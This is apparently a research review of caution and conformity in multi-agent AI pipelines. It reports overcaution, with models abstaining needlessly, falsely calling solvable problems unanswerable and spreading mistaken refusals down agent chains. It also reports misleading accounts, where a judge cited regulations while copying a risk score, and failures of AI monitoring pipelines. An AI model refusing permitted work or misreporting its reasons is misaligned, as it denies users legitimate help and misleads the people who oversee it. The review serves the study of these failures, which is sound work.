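A model can also abstain more when no earlier agent has abstained and no tool has failed. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" to the permitted answers for logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. Three commercial models chose it for 34.5% of the problems on average, and their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano chose it for 69% of the problems in one set. The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

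To test whether the word's meaning mattered, Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", and some of their written reasoning described the odd word as a stand-in for uncertainty. The researchers conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option is called.

Some of this abstention may have been sensible. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and asked the abstaining models again, the models got about 66% of the problems right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model that expects to be right two times in three should abstain if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. Abstaining is harder to justify in the 41% of "Unknown" answers where the model's written reasoning had already reached the correct conclusion.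 Still, the models chose "Unknown" much more often for problems that had no determinate answer, so they weren't choosing it at random.

In at least 95% of cases, the models explained their abstention by calling the problem objectively unanswerable, although every problem had a definite answer. In a chain of agents, the next agent would read that the request was defective, when the first had only found it hard or been drawn to the extra option.

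The experiment had no series of signals to count, but abstention rose with the number of reasoning steps a problem required. Larger models were less affected. Among instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, abstention fell as size increased, and at the two largest sizes it was close to the rate of models without instruction tuning. Many pipelines offer their agents a third choice next to "approve" and "refuse", such as "escalate". If agents treat it as these models treated "Unknown", escalations will increase before any agent has influenced another.

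### Inference or a context effect?

An agent that draws inferences should respond more strongly to more informative caution signals. It should give a reliable checker more weight than an unreliable one and ignore a signal it knows to be meaningless. A context effect doesn't depend on how informative the signal is, so researchers can distinguish it from inference by keeping the signal's form the same while changing its reliability or removing its content.

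Ling and colleagues' experiment with meaningless words is the clearest test of the second kind, and its result points to a context effect. It isn't quite conclusive, because a model might guess what the words mean, just as someone who finds a third option on a true-or-false test might reasonably guess that it stands for "can't tell" and that some questions call for it. The empty turns in Sun and colleagues' experiments leave less room for such a guess, and they still changed how often models avoided harm. This establishes a context effect on caution in general, but doesn't show that refusals work the same way.

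Random scores can't by themselves show whether a judge is drawing an inference from the score or is merely suggestible. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't tell the judges that the scores were random, so either kind of judge would mark the text down. Comparing mild failing scores with severe ones is more informative. On the creative text, 1.0 and 3.9 had the same effect, so GPT-4.1 seemed to respond to the presence of a score. On the summary it responded to the value, as an inferring judge would, but so would a judge whose answers drift towards any number in the prompt. The search experiment is similarly ambiguous, because an empty result is evidence that the index lacks an answer but also leaves a model with nothing to copy an answer from.

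A sharper test for refusals would keep the refusal's wording the same and change only what the model is told about its source. Suppose that 5% of requests are harmful and the prompt contains one refusal. One version of the prompt states that the refusing checker is right 95% of the time, for safe and harmful requests alike. The other states that the checker is right half the time, so its refusal carries no information. Before looking at the request, a correct reasoner would put the chance of harm at 50% in the first version and 5% in the second. A model that refuses equally often in both is reacting to the presence of a refusal and ignoring its reliability. A third version could show ten refusals and state that nine of them copied the first, to test for naive inference, in which the model counts the copies as independent evidence.

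How to repair a pipeline depends on why its agents become more cautious after seeing a refusal. If they draw inferences from the refusal but misjudge the evidence, a record of who checked what, and how reliably, could correct them. If the mere presence of a refusal makes them refuse, such a record may not help, and a designer would have to keep the refusal out of the prompt. Telling agents to ignore the refusal might not work, since Kapetanovic and colleagues got mixed results when they told judges to disregard earlier scores.

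## Do groups of AI agents amplify early caution or ignore it?

Groups of AI agents can amplify early caution or ignore it. When agents see a running tally of what others chose, the first few choices often settle the outcome. When agents split a project between them, they often let through a danger that a single agent would have dealt with. The studies of amplification used agents that recommended songs, shared posts, picked opinions or checked facts, and none refused anything. No published experiment seems to have tracked a mistaken refusal through a chain of agents.

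### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment on how people's choices influence one another. They placed participants in nine separate online markets that offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs, all starting with zero downloads. In eight of the markets, people could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In the ninth they couldn't, so its downloads showed which songs people liked without influence. The differences among the other eight showed how much a song's success depended on early choices. Seeing the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, particularly in a second experiment that listed the songs by popularity.

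Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, reran the design with 168,480 AI agents across 13 models. They used newly generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics, so that no model could know from its training which ones were popular. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. It looked at the 48 titles, picked four songs to read, and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently. Another 11,520 chose one after another in 16 separate worlds of 720 agents, where they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of those worlds listed the titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first.

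The researchers measured how far a world's recommendations differed from those of independent agents by adding up p × log(p/q) over all the songs, where p is a song's share of the recommendations in that world and q is its share among the independent agents. This sum, called the divergence, is zero if the shares match. If there were only two songs and independent agents split evenly between them, a 90–10 split under influence would give a divergence of 0.37. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds run under the same conditions.

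The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when the titles came in random order, and about four times when they were sorted. With sorted titles, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. Models that reason before answering diverged much less than the others, and three of them were slightly more predictable than people when the titles were sorted. Divergence also fell as scores on a general capability index rose.

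The table shows how closely songs' shares in the influenced worlds matched the choices of the first 30 agents in the same world, and how closely they matched independent taste. A perfect match would be 1. The columns for the first 30 agents compare their choices only with those of later agents.

| Population | First 30, random order | Independent taste, random order | First 30, sorted | Independent taste, sorted |
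|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

In Gemma 3 4B's sorted worlds, the first 30 agents set a ranking that the other 690 reproduced almost exactly, whatever the model would have chosen by itself. But the figures for the first 30 can overstate their influence, because agents running on the same model have similar preferences and would partly agree even without seeing the counts. GPT-5's figures may largely reflect this, since its choices also stayed close to what it chose independently.

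In 15 of the 16 human markets with visible counts, the second half of the downloads matched independent taste better than the first half. With songs in random order, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the models, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the average change was about zero when titles were sorted. The stronger models herded less but did not reliably correct the herding that occurred. A longer run might have shown more correction.

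The tally of recommendations works much like a log that records flags but not clearances, because it doesn't record when an agent reads a song and rejects it. A dashboard that puts the most-flagged requests at the top would resemble the sorted worlds, in which 12 of the 13 models diverged further from independent taste. However, the agents had to choose four songs to read from their titles alone, so they had little evidence to weigh against the counts. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, divergence fell. A checker that reads every request in full has more evidence of its own, so it may follow other agents' flags less than these agents followed recommendations.

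### When a group stays stuck

A group of agents can settle on an answer that few of its members would pick if the others were evenly split. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on topics from drug policy to cats and dogs. They gave each of 50 agents a starting opinion, then repeatedly picked one at random, showed it all the others' current opinions, and asked which opinion it supported.

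One formula described nearly all the results. Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. An agent picks the first opinion with probability

½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning. A group can stay stuck against its leaning if β is above 1 and h is smaller in size than

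√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β)),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

Suppose the two opinions are "approve" and "refuse", the request is safe, and β is 2, a value chosen for illustration. The limit for h is then 0.27. If h is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split approves 69% of the time. The group moves toward refusal if more than about 72% of its agents are refusing, and toward approval if fewer are. When 80% are refusing, for example, an agent approves only 17% of the time, so refusals spread until they level off at about 94%. When 60% are refusing, the group drifts back to almost unanimous approval. With a stronger leaning, h = 0.3, an agent that sees an even split approves 77% of the time, and the group returns to approval from any starting point.

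The experiments showed the same pattern. On one contested political question, groups running on Gemma 3 27B always ended on the same side when they started evenly split. When 70% of the agents started on the other side, some groups ended on each side. When 90% did, nearly all groups stayed on that other side. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, groups ended on the side the agents already leaned toward, whatever the starting split. Groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the questions with Gemma 3 27B, and on about 30% with GPT-5 mini. By analogy, a mistaken run of refusals should last longest on borderline requests, such as the administrator's request in the running example.

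The set-up probably made agents more conformist than they would be in a working pipeline, because they had no evidence about the question except other agents' opinions and couldn't see their own earlier answers. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B conformed to a majority on 89% of questions when its earlier answer was hidden, compared with 8% when it could see that answer. Agents that conformed still computed part of the reasoning behind their original answer while stating a different one, so the group lost evidence that those agents still had, as in an information cascade.

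De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow majorities more closely, whereas Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in more capable ones. The tasks may explain the difference. De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or down where models offered it, and gave the models only a list of opinions to judge. Hashemi and colleagues' song agents could read lyrics. A more capable model may make better use of whatever is in its prompt, so that it follows the majority when it has no other information but uses the lyrics when they are available. Neither study tested this explanation.

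### How far influence travels

In both the song and the opinion experiments, every agent saw everyone else's choices, but in many systems an agent sees only a few others. Baumann and Starnini, whose agents decided whether to share political posts, tested whether they could predict what a whole network does from a single agent's behaviour. They asked a single agent the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared. They used the answers to predict cascades in networks of 1,000 agents.

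The predictions closely matched full simulations, including the point at which a post suddenly spread to most of the network. When the researchers averaged the responses of agents with different numbers of contacts, the method predicted large cascades from too few starting agents for three posts and missed a sudden jump on a sparse network for the fourth. The method worked because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. An operator could measure an agent's response to flags in the same way, but would have to test it in groups of the same size as those it will work in. Agents that remember earlier messages would be harder to predict.

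Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the connections among seven agents that judged whether published claims were true or false. This task is closer to flagging than recommending songs is. Each agent saw two others' verdicts in the sparsest network and all six in the densest. Denser groups of GPT-4o agents agreed sooner and were right more often, with accuracy rising from 79% to 85% at the best setting. But dense connections also produced more wrong verdicts that the agents held with high confidence.

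Most of the influence in this experiment came from a formula that combined each agent's verdict with its neighbours' using a fixed weight. Even when that weight was zero, GPT-4o agents reached agreement in 2.9 rounds with six neighbours and 5.0 rounds with two. Their prompts still contained the neighbours' verdicts, so the faster agreement with six neighbours probably reflects the model's own tendency to adopt those verdicts.

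Han and colleagues also tested teams in which agents reported up a hierarchy to one agent that made the decision. The team's accuracy depended mainly on that agent's model. It was 82% with GPT-4o at the top and 77% with GPT-3.5, although in both teams the agents below were split evenly between the two models. GPT-4o's final decision matched 87% of the verdicts from the GPT-4o branch and 74% of those from the GPT-3.5 branch. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards agents of the same model. But agents that share a model tend to reach the same verdicts without any contact, so agreement alone doesn't establish a bias.

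Early influence may fade as agents pass their conclusions down a chain. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) showed one agent a set of public comments that shifted its judgment, then tracked the shift as later agents received its conclusion. When later agents didn't see the comments, the shift shrank by 54% over two handovers. At that rate, only about a tenth would remain after six. More of the shift survived when later agents did see the comments. A shift in a judgment on a scale can fade gradually like this, but a refusal can still stop the task even after it has been softened.

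### The nearest evidence on refusals

The closest tests of refusals cover only one step. One is the search experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, but its signal came from a tool and concerned missing information. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) gives a small example with safe tasks. In 250 runs, a checking step wrongly halted four harmless plans, all of which contained cautious wording, such as an instruction to verify the user's permission first. The planning step's caution had apparently made the next step suspicious. Estimating the spread number R from this would also require knowing how many cautiously worded plans passed the check.

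*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that an agent was less likely to comply with a harmful request after another agent refused it. The study paired a planner (Claude Haiku 4.5), which turns a request into steps, with an executor (GPT-4o-mini), which carries them out. The executor complied in 6.3% of cases when the planner refused and in 78.6% when the planner produced steps.

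These figures are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. The executor received the planner's reply in place of the original request, so after a refusal it had almost nothing to carry out. The planner also probably refused the most obviously harmful requests and wrote plans for those that any model would accept more readily. An executor without a planner complied 64.4% of the time, which suggests that a plan can make an executor more likely to comply, but that comparison used differently worded requests. The language model that judged the executor's compliance also counted more answers as compliant than two other models did.

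### Teams that overlook a danger

The opposite failure appears when a team has to notice a problem for itself. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other.

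The teams' programs missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

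Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it, which psychologists first studied in bystanders to emergencies. The coders mostly kept to their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real records and to discover that it was missing patients. When they discovered the problem, they were also less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said another agent should make the repair, some argued no repair was needed, and some carried on without comment.

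On the sepsis job, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Adjusting for attempted fixes reduced the gap most. On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap. The researchers observed the behaviours but didn't assign them, so neither figure proves that the behaviours caused the gap.

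In most of these teams, no agent raised a caution signal for the others to amplify or ignore. On average, an agent noticed harm in about 27% of the ordinary teams' sepsis runs and 7% of their recommender runs. A team that is quick to copy flags can therefore still miss dangers that lie between its members' tasks, because no agent raises the first flag.

### What decides which failure appears

The effect of a caution signal depends largely on whether it blocks the work or only comments on it. The planner's refusal took the task away from the executor, while in the search experiment a warning next to the usual passages hardly changed what agents did. The surrounding software can also override a refusal. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes systems that treat an agent's refusal as a technical error, tell it that the previous attempt failed, and make it try again. After one Llama 3 model was trained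 to resist attacks, the share of its tasks caught in long runs of retries rose from 13% to 36%. That study covered single agents. In a team, the other agents might see a delay without learning that one had refused.

The wording of a handover also affects whether the next agent complies. Liu and colleagues normally told the executor that the planner had validated and approved the task. When they told it to evaluate the task independently, GPT-4o-mini's compliance with harmful requests fell from 60% to 13%, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 60% to 23%. The test contained only harmful requests, so it didn't measure how many safe ones the more sceptical executors would have refused. A note reading "flagged as possible sabotage" might push a later agent towards refusal just as "approved" pushes it towards compliance, and asking for an independent evaluation might weaken both effects. Nobody seems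 to have tested this with mistaken flags.

Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. Srinivasan and colleagues tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, and having agents review each other's work. None of these reliably closed the gap with the single agent. Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it, helped more. On the sepsis job, this raised the average safety score by 26 points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the single agent's advantage. On the recommender, adding only a safety lead made almost no difference.

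The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with every coder. Unlike the lead, the specification seems to have worked by making each agent more conservative in its own part. It didn't make agents test more or notice more harm. On the sepsis job, the combination raised the score by 32 points, putting teams ahead of single agents. It also led to higher costs, because a more sensitive program treats more patients.

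In the company pipeline from the running example, the way authority and responsibility are divided can cause either failure. If any agent can stop a request but none has the authority to clear it, a mistaken flag stays in force until the human reviewer reaches it. A correct flag may lead to nothing when every agent can comment but none is responsible for the outcome. The same pipeline can have both problems, with too much caution at the safety checker and neglect among agents that each handle a small part of the job.

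Different models can react to their peers in opposite ways. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), one model rejected its simulated peers' answer almost every time, even with five of them. Another adopted the answer in 2% of cases with one peer and 27.5% with two, and its accuracy fell from 95% to 59%. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash became 11 points more compliant after an approval message and Claude Haiku 4.5 became 17 points less compliant after the same message, but neither change was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In a pipeline that mixes models, whether caution spreads from one agent to the next may therefore depend on which model receives it.

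Making agents less responsive to one another is only a partial solution, because they would also miss correct warnings. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, who found that measures that helped models resist wrong peers generally made them less receptive to correct ones. Reasoning helped models both resist wrong peers and accept correct ones on questions they could work out themselves, but the trade-off remained on harder tests of science and factual recall.

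## Does hiding earlier verdicts keep judgments independent?

An agent makes a blind judgment when it can't see earlier verdicts or scores, which stops it from copying them directly. But the judgment still isn't independent if an earlier agent saw a verdict and then chose which evidence to pass on, and blinding can't help an agent that judges badly by itself. Blinding also requires several agents to examine the same request. Leaving the verdicts in view and instructing agents to think for themselves would take much less work, if it kept their judgments independent.

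### Instructions to ignore earlier verdicts

Kapetanovic and colleagues, whose judges marked texts down after seeing an invented failing score, tried two such instructions on GPT-4.1. The invented score lowered one summary's mark by 0.43 points with no extra instruction, 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and 0.63 with an instruction to analyse the text step by step. With the warning, a very low invented score no longer lowered the mark more than a mildly low one, but any failing score still lowered it.

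The warning worked better in the compliance check of messaging campaigns, where seeing an invented false label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label. With step-by-step analysis, its accuracy was 68% without the label and 63% with it. The same warning failed on one task and worked on another, so a designer would have to test it on the agents' actual work.

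Hiding only the name of the agent that gave a verdict does little to keep judgments independent. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), six models answered questions and then read a repeated statement such as "The answer is X", with no source. When the statement was wrong, they abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers just asked the question again.

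Instructions that make a model firmer against wrong peers also make it less likely to accept correct ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 open models exam questions, then told them that a group of other models all agreed on a different answer. On a broad test of general knowledge, the models on average kept 75% of their correct answers when the group was wrong (resistance) and corrected 60% of their wrong answers when the group was right (receptivity).

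When the models were prompted to reflect, their resistance rose by 7.9 points and their receptivity fell by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo tried to avoid this trade-off with a prompt to decide on the merits and change an answer only for a reason the model could name. Resistance rose by 4.9 points, but receptivity still fell by 10.7. A model that sees an assertion without reasons can't distinguish a confident peer that is wrong from one that is right, so an instruction to be firmer affects its response to both.

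The one exception was reasoning before answering. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 points on subjects such as mathematics and physics, but made no clear difference to either on subjects that depend on recall.

Whether firmness does more good than harm depends on how often each situation arises. Out of every 1,000 requests in the running example, 152 safe ones and 8 harmful ones get a refusal from the first agent and a "safe" reading from the second. If the reflection prompt changed the second agent's decisions at the rates Hussain and Nielbo measured, it would let through about 12 more safe requests and about 1.2 more harmful ones. The benefit and harm would be roughly equal if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false refusal, but the harm would be greater if a miss is 40 times as bad.

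*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports that wrong peers were more persuasive than right ones for four small models, which makes firmness look more attractive. With a mixed panel of six simulated peers, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers, compared with 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose less, from 32.7% with the mixed panel to 51.5% when all six peers were right.

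However, the right answer already had three votes in the mixed panel, while each wrong answer had at most one. That makes the benefit of right peers look smaller and the harm from wrong ones look larger. By contrast, Hussain and Nielbo found that right peers corrected 60% of wrong answers on the general-knowledge test, while wrong peers overturned 23% of correct ones. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) also found that models in debates were more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one when at least one peer had the right answer. But nearly half of the agents that started out wrong had no such peer.

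None of these experiments on exam questions involved refusals or flags. Across them, prompts alone rarely made a model more selective about which changes to make. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, an instruction to reconsider cut harmful changes from 64% to 41%, but also cut helpful ones from 53% to 33%.

### A monitoring pipeline that copied a score

A designer can instead remove the earlier verdict from the prompt. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this in a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. Their results directly concern flags, but the judge copied a detector's risk score rather than another agent's verdict.

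The pipeline starts with two detectors. One gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1, and the other scores the wallets linked to it. An investigating agent, which can see these scores, uses tools to gather evidence. A compliance agent looks up clauses in six regulatory documents. A language model, the judge, then reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's score, and decides whether to flag the transaction. A check called the gate cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses don't support it. Finally, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet that scores at least 0.90, whatever the judge decided.

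To test whether the judge used the evidence, the researchers gave it the same case twice and changed only the risk score, from 0.10 to 0.90. They used two kinds of case. The readable cases described in plain terms either a breach of the rules or similar behaviour that complied with them. The Bitcoin cases were real transactions described by anonymous numerical features that even an expert couldn't interpret. The researchers also compared the pipeline's prompt, which tells the judge to match its verdict to a risk level derived from the score, with a neutral prompt that describes the score as an uncertain estimate. The table shows how many percentage points the flag rate rose when the score was raised, where 100 means that the score alone determined the verdict.

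| Judge | Readable cases, pipeline's prompt | Readable cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin cases, pipeline's prompt | Bitcoin cases, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (deployed) | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The deployed judge followed the score in nearly every case. Part of this effect came from the pipeline's prompt, since the neutral prompt halved it on readable cases. The two larger models relied much more on the evidence when they could read it. On the Bitcoin cases, every model followed the score completely under the pipeline's prompt. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5 14B never flagged these transactions, so its effect of zero doesn't indicate independence.

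Following the detector's score is reasonable when the other evidence is unreadable, because the detector ranks an illicit transaction above a licit one about 87% of the time. Following the score is harder to defend when readable evidence plainly contradicts it. In those cases, the deployed judge followed the wrong score 96% of the time, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Finding out which component decided

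A judge that copies a score does little damage if its verdict has no effect on the outcome. Chaughule and colleagues therefore reran the pipeline with some of its components switched off. They decided in advance that a switched-off judge would abstain, a switched-off gate would let every flag through, and a switched-off rule would never fire.

For a single case, the simplest test is to switch off one component and see whether the outcome changes. This fails if two components would each have flagged the case alone, because switching off either one then changes nothing. The researchers therefore count how many other components they would have to alter before switching off this one changed the outcome. If that number is k, the component's responsibility is 1/(1 + k). In the two-component example, k is 1, so each component's responsibility is 1/2.

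To compare components over many cases, they use a measure from game theory called the Shapley value. Suppose they switch on the judge, the gate and the fixed rule one at a time. A component's credit is

average over all six orders of (chance of a flag just after it comes on − chance just before).

Suppose the judge flags, the gate cancels the flag and the fixed rule doesn't fire. If the judge comes on first, it raises the chance of a flag from 0 to 1 and the gate lowers it back to 0. If the gate comes on first, neither changes the chance. Averaging over the two orders gives the judge a credit of ½ and the gate a credit of −½.

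Across 120 transactions, the pipeline's average flag rate was 58.7%. The fixed rule accounted for 55.4 percentage points of that, or about 94%. The judge added 11.9 points and the gate subtracted 8.7. The judge's entire contribution was false alarms on licit transactions that the researchers had included as controls, and the gate cancelled most of them.

The third part of the method traces the score's influence by giving the judge one score and the rules another. The deployed judge flagged nothing at scores of 0.1 and 0.3 and everything at 0.7 and 0.9. But changing the judge's score changed the chance of a final flag by less than four percentage points, because the gate passed only 32 of the judge's 600 flags and the fixed rule decided the rest.

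When the researchers hid the score and replaced the regulatory clauses with ones that didn't apply, the deployed judge still flagged 90% of the readable violations. The pipeline's logs would have given a different impression, because the judge's justifications cited regulations and a later check confirmed that the quoted text existed. An agent that reads such a flag might take the citation as a separate reason for suspicion.

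The researchers also found that a fault had silenced one judge. In the original runs, the server had truncated long prompts without reporting it. When they reproduced a short limit, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases. A reader who treated the missing flags as clearances would have counted verdicts the judge never gave.

### When the evidence gives the score away

In the blind version of the pipeline, the judge's prompt contained no scores, and any disagreement between the judge and the fixed rule went to a human. The deployed judge then flagged all 120 transactions, so a flag did not change the odds that a transaction involved wrongdoing. The judge had been copying the score and could not tell the cases apart without it.

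Qwen2.5 14B wrongly flagged 72% of the licit transactions with high scores and 37% of those with low scores, even though it couldn't see the scores. It had seemed to do better because it cleared some transactions and flagged others.

The investigating agent is the likely cause, because it had seen the scores before it gathered the evidence. High-scoring and low-scoring transactions differed in the number of wallets it looked up, the errors its tools returned and whether it ran out of steps. A statistical model given only the form of the evidence could pick out the high-scoring member of a pair about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores also affected the search for legal clauses. In the readable cases, searches tied to the score found only 14% of the relevant clauses, while searches based on the facts of the case found 52%.

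Blinding therefore has to begin where agents gather the evidence. In the company pipeline, hiding the intake agent's flag from the safety checker would have achieved little, because the checker would still have received a plan with the deletion missing. The company would have needed to hide the flag from the planner too, or give the checker the administrator's original request and a plan from another agent that hadn't seen the flag.

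Even then, the checker needs usable evidence and the ability to judge it. On a separate set of Bitcoin transactions, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit ones and 18 of 48 licit ones. A flag multiplied the odds of wrongdoing by only about 1.2, compared with 4 in the running example, and hiding the score from the judge barely changed this. On a larger set, a simple statistical model that combined ten features of the transaction network multiplied the odds by about 3.2, so there was usable evidence that the pipeline didn't use.

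The same researchers found a similar weakness in OCR-APT, a published system that writes reports on suspected cyberattacks. They gave its language model 8 malicious and 18 harmless records. The model called all 26 malicious, even after the researchers removed the wording that presented each record as an alert. They used a small Llama model instead of the one the system's developers chose, so the system may do better with its original model.

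Only 8 of the 120 transactions in the audit's main comparison were illicit. All the evidence in that comparison came from an investigator that had seen the scores, so the audit can't show how much a pipeline that was blind from the start would gain.

### Blind second opinions in medicine and forensics

Hospitals have compared blind and informed checking on a far larger scale. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and either can recommend recalling her for further tests, which amounts to a flag. If the readers disagree, one or more others arbitrate. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.1 million screenings. In about a third of them, the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision.

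When the first reader recommended recall for a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 69.8% of the time if they could not see that verdict and 74.7% if they could. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second recommended recall 2.3% of the time in both conditions. Second readers thus appear to have been influenced by recall recommendations but not by all-clear verdicts. The effect is small, and with one second reader per case it gives a spread number R of about 0.05.

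Copying matters here because an agreed recall usually takes effect without arbitration. The running example exaggerates this effect to make it visible. When two agents judge 1,000 requests without seeing each other's verdicts, they disagree on 320, which go to a reviewer, and they both refuse the same 38 safe requests. If the second agent copies every refusal by the first but otherwise judges for itself, only 160 requests go to the reviewer, but the agents refuse 190 safe ones without review.

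The English results differ in the same direction, but by much less. With blind second readers, 3.96% of women were recalled after arbitration, compared with 4.16% without blinding. The share of recalled women who had cancer was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without, and the cancer detection rate was about the same. Blinding may not explain all of the difference, because first readers also recommended fewer recalls at centres where the second reader was blind. Those centres may have had more experienced staff or different patients.

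The opposite happened in a Dutch programme without arbitration, where a recommendation from either reader was enough for a recall. Cooper and colleagues report that blind double reading there caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% when the second reader knew the first reader's decision, but false recalls rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. Under that rule, copying a recall makes no difference, since the first reader's recommendation is already enough. The extra recalls should therefore come from women whom the first reader had cleared. A pipeline in which any agent can veto a request could likewise refuse more safe requests after blinding, if its agents had been deferring to earlier approvals.

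Radiologists can follow software much more closely than these figures suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest.

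Forensic laboratories often have a second examiner verify the conclusion of the first, and the second examiner frequently knows what that conclusion was. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call this practice "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. They cite one field study of firearms casework, in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the verifier was blind to the first examiner's conclusion. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher status than the verifier. The correct answers in those cases were unknown, so the study shows that verifiers follow the first examiner, but not that blind verifiers are more accurate.

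Evidence from laboratory practice is similar. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, about 95% of examiners reported that a verifier "rarely" or "never" disagreed with them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes a laboratory that completed 40 blind firearms verifications. The two examiners initially reached different conclusions in 8 of them and resolved all 8 by discussion. But discussion can let examiners influence each other again, and the website Forensic Resources notes that higher-status examiners have a large influence on the outcome.

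Blind checks still miss errors that both examiners are prone to make. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners wrongly concluded that 8.8% of matching pairs of prints came from different sources. If these errors were independent, a second examiner would repeat about 9% of them, but the study's estimate is 19%. When the same examiners saw the prints again months later, they repeated 30% of their own errors. Two blind agents running on the same model may be more like one examiner looking twice than two different examiners.

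### What blinding costs

Every blind judgment repeats work. In the firearms survey, the most common estimate for a case involving bullets was two to four hours, and a full blind verification could take just as long. Agents work faster, but five agents that each read a long case file use about five times as many tokens as one agent that reads it and passes on a verdict.

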